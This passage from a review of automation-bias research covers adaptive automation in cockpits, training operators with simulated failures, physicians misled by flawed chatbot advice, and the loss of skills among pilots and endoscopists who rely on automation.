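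Switching the help themselves may also have kept students more aware of whether they or the computer was handling the gauges. In the first experiment, students made more mistaken key presses when the computer did all the switching than when they could switch the help off. This difference disappeared in the experiment with the tone, but a comparison between two experiments is only suggestive.

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of deciding when automation takes over, using 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flying hours. The pilots had to track a target, manage fuel, answer radio calls and respond to warning lights, all at the same time. A computer estimated their workload from the known schedule of tasks, which avoided the problem of unreliable sensors. In one version, the computer suggested when the pilots should hand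 over a task or take it back. In the other, it made the switch itself, and the pilots could neither refuse a switch nor request one.

Pilots who made the changes themselves understood the situation better, scoring 0.84 out of 1 on questions about it, compared with 0.64 when the computer took over. Some of this advantage may come from a question about which tasks had been automated, since it is easier to remember a change you made yourself. On questions about what was on the display at that moment, these pilots did slightly worse. Workload did not clearly differ between the two versions.

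Pilots also looked at the automated fuel task about half as much when they themselves had chosen to hand it over. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust. It could equally be complacency, because the researchers had set the automation to score only about 80% on that task. An operator who chooses to delegate may feel less need to check.

Another compromise is to divide a task so that the person always performs the last step. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013), 12 pilots flew a simulator in which a computer found and identified ground targets. In one version the computer also fired, and in the other the pilot did. Pilots responded faster to warning lights and gauges when they did the firing, although this gave them more to do. One possible reason is that when the computer fired, they had to keep count of its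 hits.

When the machine proposes to take over, the operator still has to respond, and some operators cannot, such as a pilot who has passed out. Vogl and colleagues cite the argument that a forced takeover can be a vital safety net when an operator is incapacitated or slow to respond.

Crews can make much of this decision in advance by agreeing on rules. A rule might require the crew to turn on the autopilot before investigating a fault, and to assign one pilot to do nothing but watch the flight. On Flight 401, the captain had the autopilot turned on but didn't assign anyone to watch the flight. Montgomery notes that planned changes reduce confusion about who is doing what because they are predictable, but that they are less useful in unpredictable situations such as emergencies. A rule with a broad trigger, such as any unexplained warning, should work better in those situations than one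 that lists particular faults.

### What operators should practise

Operators should practise engaging an aid before a busy period, while they still have time to set it up. They should learn roughly how long a job must last for the aid to be worth setting up, and rehearse the set-up until it is quick, so that the aid is worthwhile for shorter jobs too. Montgomery's students did not ask for more help as their work got harder, so it is probably safer to base the decision on something visible, such as a second aircraft on a crossing path, than on a feeling of being overloaded.

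Operators need as much practice at dropping the aid as at using it. Good reasons to drop it are that it has started making errors, that conditions have moved outside what it was designed for, or that checking it takes longer than doing the job. In a simulator, instructors could make the aid fail gradually and see how long each operator keeps using it. They should also include sessions in which it makes one mistake and then works well, because some of the quiz teams gave up on their AIs far too soon. Before taking a task back, the operator should read the instruments and find out what state the machine has left things in.

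## Does training reduce over-reliance?

Wiener and Curry called for training in how to monitor automation but offered no method. An instructor could let trainees experience the machine's failures in a simulator, or explain in a classroom when and why it fails. Explaining is much cheaper because it needs no simulator and one lecture can reach hundreds of people. The evidence for practice with failures is stronger, although practice seems to protect people mainly against the kinds of failure they have practised.

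### A simulated life-support system

Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed research on complacency with Parasuraman in 2010, led much of the research on practice with failures at the Berlin Institute of Technology. The Berlin experiments used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Its subsystems automatically keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and other cabin conditions within set limits until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a sensor giving false readings.

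A person supervises the system with the help of an automated aid. The aid sounds an alarm when it detects a fault, then displays a diagnosis and a recommended repair. A repair takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis is right. In some versions, the person has to send the repair order and keep the faulty subsystem stable by hand during the repair. In others, the aid does both once the person approves the diagnosis.

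The person can check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the past four minutes. Each reading appears only when the person clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds. Researchers can therefore see which readings someone opened before accepting a diagnosis, and compare them with the readings needed to confirm it. The person also has to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on a symbol that appears at unpredictable times, so they have to fit checking the aid around other work.

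In an experiment with 24 people, published in 2008, those who had experienced rare failures during training checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards than those who had not. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21% of the participants followed the aid when it later gave a wrong diagnosis. Those who followed it had generally checked less. But 21% of 24 is only about five people, too few to estimate reliably how many errors the training prevented.

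### Practising with an aid that misses faults

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested the alarm and the diagnosis separately in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following the instructions. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults without the aid. On another day they practised with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred.

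The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to check it. The aid detected and correctly diagnosed all ten faults for half of the students, but missed two and correctly diagnosed the other eight for the rest. Students in the second group recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback every 20 minutes to make sure they knew about the two misses.

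Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid failed to report the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Warning only | Warning and practice with misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings called up per minute while no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |
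| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The groups were small, so 80% against 18% means roughly eight people against two, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Both groups were told that the aid could fail, but most of the people who received only this warning still missed the first unreported fault, so the warning achieved little on its own.

The group with only a warning had almost caught up by the second unreported fault. They seem to have learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training. The benefit of the training was that the first failure happened when it could do no damage. In a real plant with a very reliable alarm, an operator might work for years before the first failure, which could cause an accident.

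Practising with missed faults did not help people reject the wrong diagnosis. It did not make them check diagnoses more thoroughly either, as both groups called up about 60% of the readings needed to confirm each one. People who rejected the wrong diagnosis had checked earlier faults more thoroughly, calling up 89% of the necessary readings, compared with 49% for those who accepted it.

### Why the benefit depends on the type of failure

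The trainees who practised with misses responded reasonably to what they had seen. The alarm had failed twice in ten faults, so they checked the readings more often when no alarm was on. They had also seen eight diagnoses, all correct, which gave them no reason to doubt the next one. Lee and See would call this high specificity. It is usually desirable, but its drawback in training is that trainees learn to doubt only the functions they have seen fail.

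Bahner and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in a 2006 study. Trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the readings more often while the alarm was off. The second finding came from an exploratory analysis, which gives weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

The two errors also seem to be unrelated within individuals. In the 2008 experiment, people who missed an unreported fault were no more likely than others to follow the wrong diagnosis. With 23 participants, the experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate link, but an instructor should not assume that a trainee who notices a fault the alarm missed will also reject a wrong diagnosis.

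A 2016 experiment compared the two types of failure and left a longer gap before the test. Researchers trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process plant. Depending on the group, the automation worked perfectly, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. A week later, everyone worked for three hours with automation that failed in both ways.

People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when they encountered a wrong diagnosis. Practice with misses may have taught them that the alarm might not sound but that any diagnosis it gave would be right. Operators made far more automation bias errors when the automation misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one, which suggests that instructors with little time should prioritize practice with wrong diagnoses.

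Distrust sometimes spreads from one function to another. Bahner and colleagues did not find this, but they note that Muir and Moray did in 1996. Spreading may be more likely when people think one fault could affect both functions, such as a fault in a sensor that feeds both the alarm and the diagnosis. Instructors cannot count on distrust spreading, so they should make each function fail at least once during training.

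### The effect of one wrong diagnosis

One failure can change how people check. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students learn to diagnose faults by hand and pass a test before working with the aid. They used the more automated version of AutoCAMS, in which the aid carries out the repair itself. The researchers again warned everyone that the aid was not perfect and that they should always check it.

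For half the students, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong. All the students then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many accepted this last diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

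The earlier failure reduced these errors by 16 percentage points, but the estimate is based on only 11 errors. By a rough calculation, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from under 3 points to almost 30.

The number of correct diagnoses before the last one made no clear difference. This is mildly encouraging, since one might expect carelessness to grow with every correct output. But a run of 20 is very short compared with the thousands of correct outputs an operator of a reliable machine may see between failures.

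Students who saw an early failure trusted the aid much less at first. Their trust returned to its original level after about 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking did not slip back in the same way. Over the two hours, they called up 97.4% of the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no failure. The extra checks did not make their responses significantly slower.

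Someone relying on a trust questionnaire could therefore conclude that training had worn off when it still affected behaviour. In the 2016 experiment, differences in trust between the training groups disappeared during the test session, but that alone does not prove that people had stopped checking.

In the study by Reichenbach and colleagues, the early failure came in the same session as the final one, at most about two hours before it, so the study tested something closer to a warm-up than a training course. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that effects which take months or years to develop at work had to emerge within hours in their laboratory. One failure in a simulator might have little influence on an operator who has since watched the real machine work perfectly for a year.

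### People who check without taking in what they see

More checking would not have prevented all the errors. Of the 11 students who accepted the last wrong diagnosis, five had called up every reading they needed to tell that the aid was wrong, and the other six had left out at least one.

Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation immediately after each student's decision and asked what the student had seen. Four of the five students who had accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis could not report correctly what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the diagnosis had been right, when it was much lower. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain why they had accepted its diagnosis. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had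 checked.

The researchers collected these answers after the students had made their decisions, so a student might have read the nitrogen flow correctly and then misremembered it to fit the decision.

Another experiment in the same 2012 article by Manzey and colleagues makes this less likely as the main explanation. Of the 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis, 11 had called up everything they needed to check it. Those who rejected the diagnosis spent much longer on readings that contradicted it than on readings in earlier faults. Those who accepted it spent no longer than usual, which suggests that they never noticed the conflict. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

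The share of these errors ranges from about 20% of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis in the 2008 experiment on missed faults to 61% in the experiment with 18 errors. Even the lower figure matters for course design, because a trainee can complete a checklist as mindlessly as Bainbridge's operators filled in their logs. An instructor who only checks that trainees open the right displays would pass people who had not understood what was on them.

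People also skipped checks that took more effort. They could confirm some faults in AutoCAMS only by operating a control and watching what happened. People whose aid made the repairs itself were especially likely to skip this step, perhaps because they otherwise never had to operate the controls. Practising the manual task may therefore help people carry out checks as well as prepare them to take over.

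### Failures that come as a surprise

Instructors often tell trainees which failure they are about to practise, so trainees don't have to notice or diagnose it themselves. Van Leeuwen (2020) notes in *The Effectiveness of Simulating Active Problem Solving in Pilot Training* that airlines have a limited number of training scenarios, so refresher courses become predictable. Pilots learn to carry out the right procedure for a known problem but get less practice at diagnosing an unfamiliar one.

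Van Leeuwen trained 20 private pilots in a moving simulator of a light aircraft with electronic displays. All of them practised the same autopilot failures, but only half were told in advance what would go wrong. Both groups then faced some failures from their training and some new ones.

The pilots who had trained without notice reacted somewhat faster to the new failures and kept the autopilot working at its highest level for longer, while those who had trained with notice did somewhat better on the failures they had already practised. Both differences were moderate, but neither was statistically significant. With ten pilots in each group, an experiment has less than a one in five chance of detecting a true difference of that size, so the result is weak evidence on whether surprise helps. Another limitation is that the thesis measured how well pilots dealt with a failure, which is not quite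 the same as whether they relied on the autopilot too much.

### Teaching people about the machine's limits

A short warning that a machine can fail seems to protect poorly against over-reliance. The students in the Berlin experiments had heard such a warning, as had those who used the automated aid in Skitka's experiment. After the task, 37 of Skitka's 40 aided students still knew that the aid was not completely reliable, so forgetting the warning cannot explain most of the times they followed a wrong prompt.

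Teaching people more fully about the errors that automation bias causes may work better. Skitka et al. (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, compared people working alone with two-person crews and varied their instructions. Training that focused on automation bias and these errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A second crew member did not reduce either type.

One possible explanation is that a prompt from the machine reminds people of what they have learned. Someone who reads "shut down the engine" can recall the lesson about checking such instructions, but nothing reminds them when the machine fails to report a problem. If that is right, lessons about automation bias would work well alongside practice with missed faults, which made people look at their instruments more when no alarm was on.

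### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

Employers who introduce AI systems often rely on teaching staff what the systems can and cannot do. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course of this kind. The course covered the capabilities of large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), how to write instructions for them, and how to evaluate their output critically.

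Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. Half the physicians, chosen at random, had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. They meant trained doctors to be able to identify these errors, according to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from then graded the diagnoses and reasoning.

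Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

The drop was probably larger than these averages in the three cases with planted errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, a 14-point drop across all six means a drop of about 28 points in the cases that contained them. Some physicians may not have seen the errors, since about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

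In this trial, 20 hours of training did not prevent the harm from bad advice, but the trial cannot show whether training reduced that harm, because every participant had taken the course. The results would be the same whether flawed advice would have lowered untrained physicians' scores by an average of 28 points, in which case the course halved the harm, or by 14 points, in which case it had no effect.

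Part of the 14-point difference may not reflect over-reliance either. A physician who notices a wrong recommendation and ignores it has to solve the case without help, so they could score lower than a physician in the other group, who gets a useful answer, without having been misled. A group with no access to ChatGPT would have shown how much of the difference came from being misled and how much from missing good advice.

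To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then give some in each group flawed AI advice and others sound advice. If the course works, flawed advice should lower the scores of trained physicians less than those of untrained ones. Researchers should also check that trained physicians still benefit from sound advice, because a course that taught them to ignore the AI would also protect them from its errors.

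*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* also describes the value of such training as unknown, and all 60 physicians in the 2025 trial it reports had received training too. Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave AI-trained physicians warning cues as they worked, as a further safeguard on top of their training.

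### Medical students and members of the public

Studies of shorter courses leave the same question open. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), second-year medical students were given a lecture on what AI can do and where it fails. They then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked them again.

Among 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using the AI and 26 became less accurate. Accuracy rose overall, and the students who had done worst on their own gained most, though they also had the most room to improve. Students whose accuracy changed in either direction reported more influence from the AI than those whose accuracy stayed the same. They evidently knew that the AI had affected their answers but could not reliably tell whether it had helped.

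All the students attended the lecture, so it is impossible to say how many would have become less accurate without it. Hayden and colleagues suggest combining such teaching with practice cases and a teacher-led discussion afterwards. The discussion could show students which of their changes were mistakes, feedback that the students in this study lacked.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, did include groups that received less information. They showed 418 adults in the United Kingdom an AI's assessments of whether photographs of moles and other skin marks showed melanoma. Before starting, one group saw no example predictions, and others saw examples in which the AI was confident, unconfident or both. A fifth group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture slightly could greatly change the AI's assessment. Everyone then rated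 their trust in 15 predictions and estimated how accurate each one was.

Telling people about this weakness had no reliable effect on their general trust in the system once the researchers accounted for differences between participants. It did affect how they rated individual predictions, compared with the group that saw no examples. But the effect on calibration appeared under only three of six standards of accuracy for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy. It made no clear difference whether the examples showed the AI at its best or its worst.

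Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular predictions people saw mattered more than the information they received beforehand. The set of predictions accounted for about 31% of the variation in calibration, the gap between a person's trust rating and the AI's actual performance, while the information accounted for about 3%. But this comparison exaggerates the importance of experience, because the AI's performance on several of the standards differed between sets. Someone who rated every prediction at 70% would be well calibrated for one set and badly calibrated for another without having learned anything. In the raw ratings, the set accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the information added 5.4%.

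People's calibration did not improve over the 15 predictions. One likely reason is that only the researchers knew the true diagnoses, so participants did not find out when the AI was wrong. By contrast, the trainees who practised with missed faults in AutoCAMS had feedback after each session. Working with a fallible machine may teach people little unless they discover its mistakes. The skin study measured what people thought of the predictions, so it does not show whether they would have acted on them.

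### Can training prevent automation bias?

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey stated that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that both experts and novices are prone to it. The claim about training is right if "prevent" means "eliminate". Some people who had practised with failures still missed faults or followed wrong advice, and the physicians did worse with flawed advice despite their course.

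Professional experience does not eliminate over-reliance either, though it helps. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced rated 19.8% correctly and the most experienced 45.5%.

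If Parasuraman and Manzey's statement means that training makes no difference, however, it conflicts with the evidence. Practice with faults that the automation missed cut the share of people who overlooked the first unreported fault from 80% to 18%. Experience of one wrong diagnosis cut the share who followed the next from 20.4% to 4.5%, and teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors in Skitka et al.'s 2000 experiment. Manzey does not seem to believe that training makes no difference, since the 2012 article suggests that training should take account of experience with failures and cites the review in support.

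Training can reduce errors without eliminating them, so how far an organisation can rely on it depends on the harm one error could do. If the 2010 results held at work, and 1,000 operators each received one wrong diagnosis, about 205 would follow it if they had not seen the automation fail during training, and about 45 if they had. That is a large improvement for a small amount of simulator time. But if one such mistake could destroy a plant, 45 is far too many, and the plant needs safeguards that do not depend on the operator.

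### What a training programme should contain

The parts of a sensible programme have very uneven support.

| Part of the programme | Evidence for it | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with failures of each function | Fewer missed faults in Bahner and colleagues, fewer wrong diagnoses followed in Reichenbach and colleagues | Small numbers of errors, student participants, tests within hours |
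| Feedback on every failure | Part of the successful practice with missed faults | No experiment compared practice with and without it |
| Failures without advance notice | Somewhat better handling of new failures in van Leeuwen | Only 20 pilots, and no significant difference |
| Teaching about automation bias | Fewer commission errors in Skitka et al. | No reduction in omission errors |
| General teaching about AI and its limits | Some effect on ratings of individual predictions in Ventura and colleagues | No evidence that it reduces reliance on wrong advice |
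| Practice at interpreting readings | Many errors by people who had called up all the right readings | No test of such practice |

Practice with failures should come first. An instructor can begin by listing what operators depend on the machine to do, such as raising alarms, diagnosing faults, recommending repairs and carrying them out. The machine should then fail at each of these in the simulator, without warning and while the trainee has other work to do. For a medical chatbot, these failures might include leaving out a likely diagnosis, inventing a test result and recommending the wrong treatment.

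After each failure, the instructor should show the trainee what the machine got wrong and which reading would have revealed it. To discourage checking without understanding, the instructor could ask trainees before they open a display what they expect to see if the machine is right, and afterwards what they saw. Reichenbach and colleagues used questions about the readings only to find out why people had made errors. Using such questions for practice is reasonable, but it needs testing.

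The programme should also include plenty of correct output, because trainees who see a machine fail constantly may learn to reject its advice. In the 2008 experiment, the aid missed two faults in ten during practice, which would be intolerable in most real systems. The studies by Bahner and colleagues and by Reichenbach and colleagues measured how often people missed faults or followed bad advice, but gave no figures for how often they rejected good advice. An instructor should therefore tell trainees that failures are more common in the simulator than at work, and should count the correct outputs they reject as well as the errors they miss.

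Classroom teaching can explain why and under what conditions the machine fails, which a few simulated failures cannot cover. It should also cover automation bias, given the result in Skitka et al. But a certificate from such a course is poor evidence that someone can supervise the machine safely, as the trial with physicians showed.

Nobody yet knows how often operators should repeat the practice. The 2016 experiment tested people after only a week, and the Berlin experiments tested them within hours. An organisation could find out by giving operators an unannounced failure in the simulator one, three, six or twelve months after training. Each interval needs a separate group, because experiencing another failure retrains people.

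## Do supervisors keep the skills they need to check the machine and take over?

Practice with failures helps only if trainees can tell a wrong output from a right one. They learned to do that by doing the job themselves, but automation now does most of it. A pilot who can no longer work out where to begin a descent cannot tell when the flight computer starts it 20 miles too late, and has to trust the computer or guess. Bainbridge expected skills to decay in this way among operators who take over only when something is wrong.

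To take over, a supervisor must be able to control the machine by hand, read its state from the instruments, and work out what to do next. Checking the machine mostly requires the last two skills, so an operator could handle the controls well and still have lost the ability to supervise.

### What fades in an automated cockpit

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

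Airline pilots have a different problem, because they fly constantly but mostly watch the automation. Casner and colleagues tested whether watching closely is enough to keep their skills fresh. They studied 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown about 17,800 hours on average, in a simulator with various parts of the automation turned off. An experienced 747 pilot in the other seat carried out their requests but offered no advice and pointed out no problems.

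The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well. Only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off (the flight director shows pilots which control movements to make), yet the group made few serious errors when flying this way. They had most difficulty keeping to their assigned speeds, especially when they had to break off a landing and climb away.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which follows a route they enter in advance. All of them had learned to navigate by radio beacon, but none still practised it.

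| Navigation error | Pilots who made it, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Failed to tune the radio beacon | 1 |
| Failed to set the published course for the final approach | 4 |
| Misjudged the point for breaking off the landing | 7 |
| Descended below the published minimum altitude | 3 |
| Flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing | 6 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigation error. The pilots still knew how to operate the radio equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

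The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings that normally report such failures. Pilots remarked that something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases, but they often did not follow this up. When one altimeter lagged, five pilots never compared it with the others, and all five strayed from their altitude. Seven of the 11 who did compare them also strayed. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and eight of them set it off at least four times. Pilots therefore seem to keep the ability to notice a problem better than the ability to work out what it means.

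Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures.

About every two minutes during the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when flying fully by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues think that pilots who stop following the automation lose the skills it has taken over. But the study had only 16 pilots and no earlier test scores, so the correlations could also arise because some pilots are generally less attentive.

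### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul was approaching San Francisco in good visibility. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the aircraft was well above the correct path five nautical miles from the runway. The pilot flying chose an autopilot mode to descend faster, but it began a climb towards a higher preset altitude. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into a mode that does not control speed, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. As on Flight 401, the crew were relying on a function they had switched off.

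At 500 feet the speed was correct for a moment, but the engines were idling and the aircraft was sinking at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. The crew should have abandoned the landing then. They realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, which was too late. The aircraft hit a seawall, and three of the 291 passengers died.

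Asiana's policy was to use automation as fully as possible. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the accident, reports that the airline's pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. The pilot flying had never made a visual approach in a real 777 without a glideslope, the radio beam that guides a descent, and felt stressed about making one. The NTSB concluded that with more manual flying in training, he would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power.

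That is an expert judgement about one accident, and other things also went wrong. The crew were tired, the pilot misunderstood how the autopilot and throttle worked together, and the instructor in the other seat was supervising a trainee for the first time. The pilot was still training as a 777 captain, so the problem may have been more a skill never properly learned on this aircraft than one that had faded. Formal qualifications did not reveal the gap. Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214* quotes the NTSB's finding that the pilots' certification and qualification "were not factors in the accident", although the NTSB slides describe the pilot as experienced but lacking critical flying skills.

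### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Medicine has a useful measure of unaided skill, the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the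 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so another change that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients could have differed in other ways.

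The results with AI add to the doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 points on average. If neither the doctors nor the patients had changed, the rate with AI should have been about 36%. It was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate without AI a few months earlier. Perhaps the AI helped little in these clinics, the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors searched less carefully even with the AI on.

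Lack of practice also doesn't explain the results well, because the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI. Less effort or a change in how they searched would fit better. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may shift attention from spotting growths to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. In a reply published with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors called their own study hypothesis-generating.

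Later evidence is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

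| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the AI was removed, neither Norwegian group's polyp detection differed significantly from its starting level. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their starting odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that range, although its own margin of error overlaps with it. The results for the inexperienced doctors are harder to interpret, because well over a year of extra practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

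Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss could be real but temporary. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) counts against this. The doctors in this Japanese study also worked both with and without AI during the same period, yet across 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, their detection without AI did not decline. Doctors with high detection rates at the start improved, though ordinary learning over three years could explain that.

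Together, the three studies do not establish that AI erodes doctors' ability to find growths. They are also fairly short compared with a career, and all concern visual detection, which may be more like a pilot's instrument scan than like diagnosing a puzzling failure.

### Does expertise protect against wrong advice?

When a machine is wrong, an expert is more likely than a novice to know the correct answer. Suppose an aid makes ten errors, and its errors are unrelated to its users' errors. A novice who is right 60% of the time alone could work out the correct answer in about six of those cases, and an expert who is right 90% of the time could do so in about nine. But the expert still has to do that work and then trust the result over the machine's answer.

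In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues asked 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians to think aloud while diagnosing cases with an AI that gave both correct and incorrect advice. Physicians often made wrong diagnoses because they failed to keep track of their own reasoning or to question the system's. Some then based their decisions on their beliefs instead of the patient's data, and others searched for information only superficially. The experiments included only 12 experienced physicians and produced mostly qualitative data, so they are better evidence of how physicians go wrong than of how much expertise protects them.

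Other studies suggest that expertise only partly protects people from following wrong advice. Jussupow and colleagues cite research from 2004 in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule incorrect advice in 33% to 48% of cases. In Dratsch and colleagues' later experiment, even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the AI was wrong. People who see themselves as experts also tend to be overconfident and often reject correct advice.

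The veterans in these studies also learned their jobs largely without today's automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring results on hand control assume that pilots first mastered it, and may not hold if airlines cut back that training. Working with AI does not seem to teach novices the skills they lack. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while the AI was on, but once it was off they did no better than before, after adjustment for differences between patients.

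### Manual practice and its costs

After the San Francisco accident, the NTSB asked Asiana in its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to let pilots fly manually more often, both in training and on ordinary flights. Asiana increased simulator time for landings without automation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014). Simulator sessions are safe but take pilots away from work, and they help only if they resemble the real problem. The accident pilot had practised visual approaches in a simulator, but the NTSB noted that these were unlike the approach to San Francisco.

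Casner and colleagues' results suggest that airlines should devote more practice to navigation and diagnosis than to handling the controls. Computer-based simulators may be good enough for these mental skills and should cost much less than a full cockpit. Pilots can also practise while the automation flies, by working out where the descent should begin and comparing their answer with the computer's. Crews are already supposed to make this kind of check, though it takes some attention.

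Pilots are probably somewhat less precise when they fly by hand on ordinary flights. During the simulated arrivals, the 747 pilots missed one of 48 altitude targets on autopilot and ten of 96 when flying by hand. The researchers found no statistically reliable difference, but it would still be sensible to start hand flying in good weather and light traffic, with the other pilot watching closely.

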